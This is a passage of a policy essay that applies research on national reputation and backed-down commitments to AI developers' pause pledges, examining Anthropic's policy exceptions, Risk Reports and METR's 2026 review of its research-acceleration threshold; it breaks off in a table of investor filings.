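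The reply is weaker when observers have left out a relevant type of developer. Suppose they add a third type, which would follow through 90 percent of the time if its rivals stopped as well, but only 20 percent of the time if it had to stop alone. The other two types behave as before whatever their rivals do, and all three start out equally likely. If the developer then backs down from a promise to pause alone, expected follow-through on another such promise falls from 48 to 27 percent. Expected follow-through on a promise to pause together with its rivals falls only from 72 to 63 percent, because the reversal has made the third type more likely. An observer who considered only the first two types would have lowered both expectations equally.

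## What happened to states, leaders and test subjects who backed down

In theory, anyone who sees an actor back down should trust its next commitment less. Political scientists disagree about whether people in power think this way. Most of their evidence comes from disputes between governments. Governments have backed down often enough for researchers to count the cases, and they have left records of what their leaders thought of one another.

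### The skeptics' case

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argues that a country can gain a reputation among its opponents for toughness, but not for weakness. He draws on psychological research which found that people tend to attribute an opponent's behavior to character when they dislike it and to circumstances when they like it. Opponents dislike it when a country stands firm, so they conclude that the country is tough. When it backs down, they are pleased, conclude that it had little choice, and don't assume that it will back down again in other circumstances. Mercer tested this theory against the diplomatic crises that preceded the First World War.

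By the same reasoning, we would expect people who wanted Anthropic to keep its pledge to pause to blame the company's character for the withdrawal in 2026, and people who disliked the pledge to blame competition. Each group's explanation would therefore partly reflect what that group wanted.

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied how leaders predicted what their opponents would do in a crisis. If reputation matters, those leaders should have cited their opponents' earlier retreats. He examined German views of Britain and France in 1938 and 1939, American and British views of the Soviet Union during the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, and American views of the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *The Credibility of Power* (2004) reports that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies, and dismissed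 them once it favored Germany. Press found no sign that they relied on whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments.

The Berlin crises are closer to the case of a company that has backed down and then makes a similar promise. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to settle the city's status. He let that deadline pass, then set another in 1961. Yet Press found no evidence that American officials based their predictions on the Soviet record of backing down. *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"* (Marquez, 2014) quotes Press's view that others will believe a threat if a country has the power and the interest to carry it out, "even if the country has bluffed in the past".

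Other historical studies support this. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions from US behavior in less important regions about how the United States would act in Europe or East Asia. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, cite an older finding by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who saw "massive evidence" that leaders worry about what others will infer from their conduct but "little evidence" that others infer anything about those leaders' resolve.

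If the skeptics are right, someone judging a developer's new pledge should ask what the company would gain and lose from a pause now, and who could prevent the pause. Knowing that the company backed down two years ago would add almost nothing to that judgment.

### Countries that yielded faced more challenges

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) reached a different conclusion from a larger set of cases. They used a database of 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had recently yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had recently used force and won. They left out stalemates and compromises because observers could interpret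 those either way.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded in ten years. Part of the difference arose because some countries get into many disputes, which gives them more chances both to yield and to be challenged. After adjusting for this, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found that a country that had yielded was more than twice as likely to face a challenge. They also controlled for military strength, distance, alliances and type of government. Past victories had a smaller effect. A country with no victory in ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before, but this result disappeared without the adjustment for past disputes.

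The effect of yielding also depended on how closely the new dispute resembled the old one.

| What the country yielded over the year before | Kind of new challenge | Likelihood compared with a country that had not yielded in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Any dispute | From any country | More than 2 times |
| Any dispute | From a country not involved in the earlier dispute | About 1.6 times |
| Territory | Over territory | More than 15 times |
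| Something other than territory | Over territory | No clear difference |

Most pairs of countries have no dispute in a given year, so doubling the chance of one still leaves it small. The figure for territory may also be partly due to the same quarrel resuming, since a country that has won one concession over a border may demand another. Several measures of power and interest mattered more than reputation, but the effect of yielding was slightly larger than the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair in which one country is fully autocratic.

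Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed a rate at which a reputation fades rather than measuring it. They gave a retreat its full weight in the following year and then reduced the weight by a tenth each year, so that it no longer counted after a decade. They reasoned that a country's interests change, which makes old behavior a poorer guide. They also tried other rates of decline.

They counted only disputes that the other country had started, because a government that has just backed down may pick a fight to restore its standing. In 1975, soon after the American defeat in Vietnam, Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Ford responded aggressively, partly to show that the United States still had resolve. Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic similarly found that, among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute. A developer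 that has broken a promise may likewise be especially keen to keep the next one. It would have most reason to keep a promise to pause when the pause would attract attention and do little damage to its business, but that would be weak evidence that it would keep a harder promise.

### Why leaders might not mention the record

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the skeptics overlooked evidence of reputation. In formal models, observers who see a country back down conclude that it cares less about the issue than they had thought, or finds fighting more painful. An official who draws that conclusion may write years later only that the country doesn't care enough to fight, and a historian would classify this as a judgment about interests even though it came from watching the earlier retreat. Press acknowledged that such a judgment would be evidence of reputation, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that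 he mostly looked for leaders who cited past crises directly.

The influence of an opponent's record is harder to see because leaders already know the record when a crisis begins. During the crisis, they discuss what is new, such as troop movements and diplomatic messages. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded that Britain would negotiate instead of fighting. He pointed to Britain's behavior since the Suez crisis of 1956, and to Rhodesia, where he thought it had abandoned 600,000 British subjects. A historian who read only documents from after the invasion would find no direct evidence that this history had mattered.

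Saddam Hussein reasoned similarly about the United States. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) describes how he cited the American withdrawal from Lebanon after marines were killed there in 1983. Later events, including the withdrawal of peacekeepers from Somalia, strengthened his belief that the United States would not accept the casualties needed to overthrow him.

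Costa Méndez and Saddam Hussein both relied on their opponent's record, and both were wrong. Britain retook the Falklands, and the United States overthrew Saddam in 2003. These cases are good evidence that leaders pay attention to past retreats, but poor evidence that they are wise to. Costa Méndez thought of the Falklands as another colony that Britain would give up, but the British government did not see them that way. Someone who predicts a developer's behavior from an earlier reversal can make the same mistake if the company sees the new situation differently from the earlier one.

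Reputation also affects which crises happen. Suppose a country has ten determined opponents, who never give way, and ten opportunists, who give way if it resists. If the country has a reputation for firmness, only the determined opponents challenge it, and none of them gives way. If it has a reputation for weakness, all twenty challenge it, and half give way when it unexpectedly stands firm. A researcher who studied only the crises would find that the country won more of them when it had a reputation for weakness, even though that reputation brought ten extra challenges.

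In the statement Marquez quotes, Press limits his claim to credibility "at least during crises", a limit people sometimes overlook. If past behavior mostly affects whether a challenge happens and current interests mostly affect how it ends, Press and his critics could both be largely right. For an AI company, a broken promise would then matter most before the next trigger, while officials are deciding whether to legislate and researchers are deciding where to work. Once a dangerous model exists, they would pay more attention to the company's current finances and competitors.

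### Whether the numbers measure reputation

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, another skeptic, replied to this argument in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016). Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define reputation as what others believe about a country's willingness to risk war, but she points out that they measured only how the country's past disputes ended, not what challengers believed about it. In her view, they showed that countries that are good at winning disputes get into fewer of them.

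The objection has some force, because a country might yield when its government is in trouble at home and face another challenge the next year for the same reason. Adjusting for military strength wouldn't rule this out, and neither would Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's test that allowed for permanent differences between pairs of countries. But this explanation fits the results for territory less well. A generally weak government should invite territorial challenges whatever it had yielded over, yet only yielding over territory had a clear effect. This suggests that challengers were learning something specific about what the country would defend.

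Pfundstein Chamberlain found that from 1945 to 2007 the United States always carried out the threats it made in crises to force another state to change its behavior. Yet more than half of the threats it made after the Cold War failed, which suggests that a record of following through is not enough to make the next threat work. She argues that Saddam believed the United States would attack but resisted anyway, because he doubted that it would accept heavy losses once the war had begun.

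She therefore distinguishes three kinds of willingness: to start military action, to accept the losses and expense of continuing it, and to use violence against the opponent. In 2011 the United States readily joined the air campaign in Libya but wouldn't send ground troops. The distinction between starting and continuing is also useful for judging pauses in AI development. A company that stops a training run for a week has shown that it will start a pause, but not that it will continue one for six months while its competitors release better models. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 but could not sustain the decision, and he returned within days.

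### The red line in Syria

In 2012 President Obama warned Syria's government that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". After a large chemical attack the following year, he prepared to strike and then held off, and Syria agreed to dismantle its chemical weapons program. Many of his critics believe his decision not to strike encouraged Russia to seize Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

Fisher (2016), in *The Credibility Trap*, writes that this criticism rests on the "long-debunked" idea that the United States must carry out every threat or lose its standing everywhere. He says this idea had dominated debate in Washington since the Syrian decision. *Fighting for Credibility*, a study of American reputation from the Gulf War to Syria, disagrees, arguing that scholars who dismiss reputation avoid explaining how opponents learn about a country's interests.

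There is little direct evidence about what Vladimir Putin inferred. Pfundstein Chamberlain quotes Fyodor Lukyanov, the editor of a Russian foreign policy journal, who said the two crises "had nothing to do with one another". Lukyanov was well informed, but he didn't make the decision. Russia also had much more at stake in Ukraine than in Syria, so it might have acted in 2014 even if Obama had bombed Syria.

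People disagree about whether Obama backed down over Syria. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo observe that one could say he failed to carry out his threat, or that the threat forced Syria to agree to disarm. The answer depends on whether the commitment was to use force or to stop chemical attacks. The same dispute arises when a developer promises to pause and then adds other safeguards instead. Someone who cares about the promised step will call that a reversal, while the company may say that the safeguards achieved the purpose of the pause.

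In April 2017, after another chemical attack, President Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian airfield. Good Authority's *When presidents back in to foreign conflicts, here's what happens* notes that he had repeatedly promised to stay out of the conflict. Anyone who had concluded from the 2013 retreat that the United States would never use force over chemical weapons in Syria was wrong within four years. But a different president was in office by then, so the episode can't show how much that retreat revealed about the country as a whole.

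### A laboratory version of the chain store

In a laboratory, researchers can ensure that everyone sees the retreat and knows what each player stands to gain. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had Princeton students play a version of the game about a chain store and its local rivals. Each defender met either four or eight challengers in turn. One in three defenders was a committed type, whose payoffs always made fighting the better choice. The challengers knew this proportion but not which type they faced, and they could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers. The students played the whole sequence four times and earned between $18 and $30.

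An uncommitted defender got 300 points if a challenger stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Fighting earned 90 points less than giving way, but deterring a later challenger earned 140 more, so a fight was worthwhile if it prevented even one later challenge.

Challengers who had seen a defender give way were significantly more likely to challenge that defender than those who had not. Defenders who fought their first challenger earned less in that round but more in later ones. When other students played the game only once, and so had no reputation to build, uncommitted defenders chose to fight just 8 percent of the time. This suggests that most of those who fought in the longer games did so because of what later challengers would think.

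But the students didn't follow the theory closely. With eight challengers to come, every uncommitted defender should have fought the first three, but most gave way to the first. In the games with four challengers, more than 80 percent of the first challengers entered, although the theory predicted about 36 percent. Nearly half of the uncommitted defenders never tried to build a reputation. One student advised future players to "[p]ick whatever option gives you 160 every time." Others kept fighting almost to the end, when they had little left to gain.

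These mistakes make an early fight more informative than it would be among perfect strategists. If every uncommitted defender fought the first challenger, the chance that a defender who fought was committed would stay at one in three. Even after practice, uncommitted defenders in the longer game gave way to the first challenger about half the time, so a fight raises that chance to one in two. Outsiders may therefore learn more from an AI developer's early, expensive pause than the standard model implies, if some uncommitted developers are too short-sighted to imitate a committed one. But a company has months to plan and advisers to consult, and is less likely than a student to overlook the value of a good reputation.

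Tingley and Walter warn against applying their results directly to heads of state. Their experiment shows that people can learn from a retreat when they see it clearly and know that the other player's type stays the same throughout the sequence. Outside the laboratory, people may not know whether a retreat was voluntary or whether the actor still has the same aims.

### Who carries the bad reputation

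Observers might attach a record of backing down to the country or to the leader who made the decision. Renshon and colleagues tested this with 1,804 Americans, who read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. They varied whether one country had backed down or stood firm in earlier crises, whether it still had the same leader, and how much control that leader had over foreign policy. Respondents put the chance that the country would stand firm at 35 percent if it had backed down before and 80 percent if it had stood firm. The difference was about the same whether the country was weaker than, equal to or stronger than its opponent, which counts against the view that observers look only at power.

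When the leader had complete control of foreign policy, past behavior changed the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one had taken over. So a change of leader removed almost half of the effect. It removed less when the leader had little influence over policy, 16 points compared with 24. In a second experiment, which described a confrontation between the United States and Iran in detail, a change of leader removed 5 points when the leader had little influence and 11 when he had a lot.

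Leaders matter less in the historical data. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had yielded were about as likely to face new challenges after a change of leader as before it, possibly because many leaders have limited control over foreign policy. Renshon and colleagues add that a new leader changes expectations less if he resembles the old one, for example because both attended the same schools or belong to the same cultural group. Their respondents also read short summaries that made past behavior and the change of leader hard to miss. The researchers consider the existence and direction of the effects more reliable than their exact size.

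The effect of a new chief executive on a developer's credibility should therefore depend on how much the old one controlled and how different the new one is. If a founder made most of the important decisions, replacing them with an outsider could change expectations a good deal. But most of the old record should carry over if the board promotes a deputy who helped write the abandoned policy.

### Learning from other decisions

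Observers can also learn from decisions unrelated to the promise. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, report that an aide to the Speaker of the House said the dismissals impressed Soviet officials. They argue that a domestic decision reveals more about how a leader will behave in a crisis if it involves losses similar to those of war and the leader cares deeply about the outcome. A leader with that much at stake at home is less likely to be posturing for foreign governments.

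In one experiment, 1,878 respondents received descriptions of several leaders of an invented country. Each description included four domestic decisions and one past international crisis, and respondents judged whether the leader would use force in a new dispute with the United States.

| What the leader had done | Increase in the share of judgments that he would use force |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 points |
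| Used force against protesters | 24 points |
| Taken power in a coup | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise over a major domestic policy | 7 points |
| Given a controversial speech at a university | About 2 points |

Using force against protesters was almost as informative as fighting in an earlier crisis. In a second experiment, the general pattern was similar, but no domestic decision had as large an effect as an earlier crisis.

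A developer therefore adds to its record whenever it makes an expensive decision about safety, even if it has promised nothing. If it turns down a large contract because the customer would use its models dangerously, it gives up revenue and may help a competitor, as it would by pausing. An essay by its chief executive about the dangers of AI is more like the university speech. A company that has broken a promise can begin changing what people expect before the next trigger, but only decisions that require sacrifices like those of a pause will help much.

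### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

*Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, by Allan Dafoe, Remco Zwetsloot and Matthew Cebul, examines how a country's reputation can change its opponent's behavior and, in turn, its own. If country A comes to think that country B is more determined, A may become less willing to hold out. B, expecting this, then has more reason to stand firm. In a survey of respondents chosen to be closer to policy-makers than the general public is, such beliefs about beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 percent of reputation's total effect.

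Suppose a reversal lowers people's direct estimate of a developer's resolve by 6 points. Expected follow-through then falls by 10 points in total if beliefs about what others believe account for 40 percent of the effect, and by 20 points if they account for 70 percent. This can happen even if the developer's resolve hasn't changed at first. Its staff may stop preparing for a pause because they think investors no longer expect one, and investors may then oppose a pause more firmly because nobody has prepared for it.

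### Sanctions and tariffs

A government that imposes economic sanctions usually gives up some trade, so a threat of sanctions is more like a company's promise to pause than a threat of war is. A country that often threatens sanctions also builds up a long record of carrying out or dropping its threats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo list Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013), a study of American sanctions threats, among the works that show reputation plays a role in sanctions.

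Even so, it is hard to separate the effect of having backed down from the effect of current interests. A government that drops a sanctions threat because its exporters complain may face the same complaints when it threatens another country. The second country might resist because it saw the first threat fail, or because it can see how much the exporters would lose. The problem is similar for a developer that stands to lose as much from keeping a commitment as it did when it last backed down.

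The tariffs that President Trump threatened and then postponed or reduced in 2025 raise a further difficulty, because investors' reactions can affect whether a government follows through. Suppose a tariff would lower share prices by 10 percent. If investors think it has a 60 percent chance of taking effect, prices fall by 6 percent when the president announces it. If several retreats lead them to put the chance at 20 percent, prices fall by only 2 percent. A smaller fall could also mean that investors still expect the tariff but now think it will do less damage. If falling markets helped cause the earlier retreats, a calmer market makes another retreat less likely.

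Something similar could happen to a developer that has promised to pause. If customers and investors assume it never will, they won't object when it repeats the promise, which may make a pause easier to begin. But the pause would then shock them more, and their objections would come at the hardest moment for the developer.

### How far the comparison with a company goes

A country that threatens war is threatening to harm someone else and accepting some harm to itself. A developer that promises to pause is promising to restrain itself, and the main harm falls on its own business. Determination not to give ground to rivals can therefore make a country's threat more credible but a company's promise to pause less credible. Evidence that an executive is tough in negotiations shouldn't raise anyone's confidence that the company will keep such a promise.

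Power can also make a commitment more or less credible. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) distinguishes a state's threats from its assurances that it will hold back if the other side complies. Military power makes the threats more believable and the assurances less so, because a strong state can easily attack anyway. A rich developer with a large technical lead can more easily pause, which makes its promise to do so more plausible. But it also has the most to gain from continuing, and outsiders may have little means of stopping it.

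Alliances and government debt are in some respects better comparisons than threats, because an ally promises to fight for someone else and a borrower promises to give up money. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that other countries seek out states that have honored their alliances and offer them better terms. Tingley and Walter cite Michael Tomz's finding that governments with a reputation for honesty obtained better loans. In both cases, potential partners penalize a bad record before the next promise has to be kept, when they decide whether to make a deal and on what terms. Just as a lender can charge a doubtful borrower more interest, researchers and officials can ask a developer for something in return for their trust, such as an outside check or a binding rule.

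The finding about territory suggests that observers should give most weight to reversals that closely resemble the new promise. Anthropic's withdrawal of its general pledge to pause is directly relevant to any new promise it makes to pause alone, but less relevant to a promise to keep filters against weapons misuse, which would be a much smaller sacrifice for the company. OpenAI's 2023 reversal of its chief executive's dismissal is weak evidence of whether he would choose to pause a model himself.

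An AI company's record, good or bad, may become out of date sooner than a state's. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo gave older actions less weight because interests change, and a developer's models, competitors and sources of money can change more in two years than a country's borders do in twenty. By December 2026, less than a year had passed since Anthropic withdrew its pledge, so the reversal would still count in full on their scale.

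An opponent chooses when to challenge a country and tends to do so when the country looks weak. The country can't easily hide that it yielded to an ultimatum. But an AI developer often decides for itself whether the trigger for its commitment has been reached, so a clean record is weaker evidence for a developer than for a state that has faced open challenges.

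## Conditions, escape clauses and who judges that the trigger is met

A developer that decides for itself whether its trigger has been met may also decide whether an exception applies. Suppose a company promises to pause unless a reckless competitor is about to overtake it. The company can carry on without breaking its promise or losing trust if everyone can see that such a competitor exists. But if only the company can judge what counts as reckless, it can call any failure to pause an exception.

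When a developer invokes an exception to its commitment to pause, the effect on its credibility depends on whether outsiders can check that the exception applies. Suppose a genuine exception arises one time in five, a committed developer carries on only then, an uncommitted one always carries on, and observers start by giving a 50 percent chance that the developer is committed. If it carries on and they can see that the exception applies, that chance stays at 50 percent. If they can see that it doesn't apply, the chance falls to zero. If they can't tell, it falls to 17 percent, even when the exception is genuine. An honest developer therefore has as much reason as its critics to want exceptions that outsiders can check.

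### When a tougher policy is less believable

People can trust a policymaker more while trusting his policy less. *Credibility of Policies versus Policymakers* (Allan Drazen and Paul Masson, 1994) gives the example of a man who says he is serious about losing weight and will skip dinner, then adds that he hasn't eaten for two days. His fast is good evidence of willpower, but it has also made him very hungry, so he may be less likely to skip dinner.

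In Drazen and Masson's model, a government has promised not to devalue its currency. It keeps the promise in good times but devalues if unemployment gets too high. Defending the currency this year shows that the government is tough, but it also adds to unemployment. Much of that unemployment will remain next year, when even a tough government may devalue. Drazen and Masson tested the idea on interest rates in the European Monetary System, whose members had pledged to keep their exchange rates within narrow bands, and found support for it.

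The same can happen under the follow-through rule, B + P ≥ C. Suppose the cost of pausing, C, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A committed developer pauses if the cost is 8 or less, and an uncommitted one pauses if it is 4 or less. If observers think the developer is equally likely to be either type, they expect a pause 60 percent of the time. If the developer pauses, the chance that it is committed rises from 50 to 67 percent. The chance that it will pause at the next trigger rises from 60 to 67 percent, as long as the distribution of costs stays the same.

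But the developer may have lost customers and fallen behind its rivals because of the first pause. If that adds 3 to the cost of the next pause, the expected chance that it pauses again falls to 37 percent, even though observers now think better of it. A developer that had ignored the first trigger would have a 50 percent chance of pausing at the second, because it would have kept its customers. In this example, any added cost above about two thirds of a unit outweighs the gain in reputation.

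Anthropic's old pledge was hard to keep. For the most capable models, it required security against thieves backed by governments, which Karnofsky thought might take a pause of years. A company could fail to keep such a promise even if it would reliably keep a milder one. Observers who accept that the pledge failed because it was too demanding should doubt Anthropic's next very demanding promise more than its next moderate one. But any company that has backed down would like people to blame the policy rather than its leaders.

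### Exceptions that have a price

One way to keep a promise from becoming too burdensome is to include an exception but make it painful to use. Susanne Lohmann made this argument about central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government tempted to let inflation rise can hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. If nobody can overrule her, she will hold inflation down even in a severe shock, when most people would accept more of it. But appointing her achieves nothing if the government can overrule her freely. Lohmann found that the government does best if it can overrule the banker but suffers some penalty for doing so, one not so large that it would never use the power.

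Suppose a pause would bring a developer a benefit of 2, but also a loss of 6 in an ordinary case and 15 in an emergency. Its net loss from pausing would be 4 in the ordinary case and 13 in the emergency. If the penalty for using the exception is 1, the developer will use it every time. If the penalty is 20, the developer will pause even in the emergency, unless it would lose less by scrapping the whole policy. If the penalty is between 4 and 13, the developer will pause in ordinary cases and use the exception in emergencies.

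A penalty for using the exception limits its use to cases where the developer would lose more by keeping its commitment, but the developer's loss may differ from the public's. In Lohmann's model, the government shares the public's aims, so when it badly wants to overrule the central banker, the public probably does too. A company might be just as eager to use its exception because it was about to lose its largest customer. It therefore needs to define what counts as an emergency as well as set a penalty for using the exception.

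In Lohmann's model, the government never overrules the banker, because she knows when it would and gives way just enough to prevent it. A company's safety officer might likewise avoid recommending a pause that the chief executive would reject. So outsiders can't conclude from an unused escape clause that a developer has always applied the rule in full.

### How strict the next rule should be

A company that has already backed down has to decide how much to promise next. Alessandro Dovis and Rishabh Kirpalani (2021) study this problem in *Rules without Commitment*. In their model, a policymaker is either committed to following the rule or follows it only when that is in its interest. They find that unless the policymaker's reputation is already high, the best rule is the strictest one that an uncommitted policymaker would still follow.

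For example, suppose a rule's strictness equals both the safety it provides and what the developer loses by following it. Breaking a rule destroys a reputation worth 4, so an uncommitted developer will follow rules up to a strictness of 4. Only a committed developer will follow a rule of strictness 8. If observers think the developer has a 25 percent chance of being committed, they can expect the rule of 8 to provide 2 units of safety on average, while a rule of 4 reliably provides 4. The stricter rule is better only if that chance is above 50 percent.

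This is an argument for modest promises after a reversal. But both types keep such promises, so observers don't learn which type they are dealing with, and trust recovers slowly.

Dovis and Kirpalani also find that a policymaker with a good enough reputation may do better with an opaque rule than with a transparent one. When people can't tell whether the policymaker broke the rule, they keep trusting the policymaker, and in the model their trust leads them to behave in ways that help everyone. Trust in an AI developer can be less useful, because officials who wrongly believe that a company will pause may put off rules that would require it to. That is a good reason to prefer clear triggers, even for a company that people trust.

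### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has changed both the circumstances in which it may carry on and the evidence it needs.

| Period | When Anthropic could carry on with weaker safeguards | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help in the defense | Consult governments |
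| From October 2024 | Another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and posed a serious risk to the world | Admit the overall risk from AI, including its own; invest in making the case to the U.S. government for regulation |
| From February 2026 | Whenever it lacks clear evidence of a significant lead and strong evidence that all rivals at this level are safe | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |

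Hardly anyone expected the emergency described in 2023 to happen soon. The 2024 exception required only a competitor about as capable as Anthropic and less careful, which could easily be normal in the industry. Williams and Freund conclude that this wording made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

Anthropic promised that if it used the 2024 exception, it would acknowledge the risk from its own systems and put significant effort into persuading the government to act. But it already supported some regulation, so it was willing to do part of this anyway. Lohmann's argument suggests that these requirements were probably too weak to deter a company facing a long pause from using the exception.

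The 2026 version also changes what Anthropic must do when the evidence is inconclusive. Previously, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it had evidence that a rival was dangerous. Now it can proceed unless it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are safe.

Anthropic added a milder promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for about the same cost or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Its leaders would face no extra penalty under the policy if they chose not to.

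### Whether the old rule discouraged honesty

Williams and Freund describe three courses open to Anthropic in early 2026. It could keep the pledge and pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It could keep the pledge but use the exception instead of pausing, which would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund prefer the last course, which is the one Anthropic took.

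Their comparison is persuasive if Anthropic would not have paused even with the pledge in place, as they thought likely. If it might have paused, dropping the pledge also gave up the chance of a pause.

Anthropic also argued that the pledge discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. The clearest evidence for this is its decision on February 10, 2026, that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, and it admitted that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

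But Anthropic wouldn't have lost much by answering yes. AI R&D-4 required security that the company had already put in place in May 2025, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals. It published a report on such risks from Opus 4.6 anyway. The old policy also guarded against wishful thinking by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The pressure to say no would have been much greater at the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which required, at a minimum, security against state-backed thieves.

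The new policy hasn't removed the problem of weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, issued in February under the new policy. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The miscounted answer could easily be an honest mistake, and fear of a pause is not a good explanation for it because the pause pledge was already gone.

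Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold much like AI R&D-5. This fits the claim that it is easier to be candid when candor doesn't lead to a pause, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the models had improved. A fair test would compare how similar evidence was judged under both rules, and no such comparison exists.

### From the test to the decision

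A dangerous ability can go unreported because nobody measures it, because the people who interpret the tests underestimate it, or because the people in charge decide it doesn't matter. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, most of the people responsible for these steps work for the company.

Anthropic's experts run the tests and draft the Risk Report, and separate internal reviewers then look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development can go ahead. The officer also decides what unclear parts of the policy mean. In most cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that advises on the policy, learn of the decision only after it is made. The 2025 version of the policy required the company to inform them before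 going ahead.

Many Anthropic employees can read the full Risk Report and raise concerns, but the public gets a redacted version. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

Even people inside the company can miss a failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity writer's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological weapons. Maintaining those filters is among the few things Anthropic has promised to do whatever its rivals do. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but for most of a year neither the company nor anyone relying on its promise knew about it.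 The commentary also says that models had reached the top scores on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research, so those tests could no longer measure how much further the models had advanced.

### The threshold Anthropic declared in November 2026

Anthropic revised its threshold for AI-accelerated research in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can now meet the threshold in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" that its AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so a company that doubled its pace only by buying more computers would not meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to bring even faster progress.

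The August Risk Report, which covered February to July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR was then examining Anthropic much more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

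In conclusions published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were around 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. An index that combines many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

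Even a numerical threshold can require judgment. When the best estimate is 1.9 and the true value could easily be 1.5 or 2.8, someone has to decide whether the threshold is met, and reasonable people can disagree. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, was speaking for herself in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) when she judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15, and agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models at that time was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

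METR's main complaint was about how the August report described the evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

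Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, and the company thought it was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could not have known how close the company was to the threshold. The old rule can't explain this, since declaring the threshold met no longer threatened Anthropic with a pause. The company may still have worried about publicity, helping its rivals or appearing too certain.

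Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the securities regulator changed every week or so. Zinner compares them:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors about the acceleration |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
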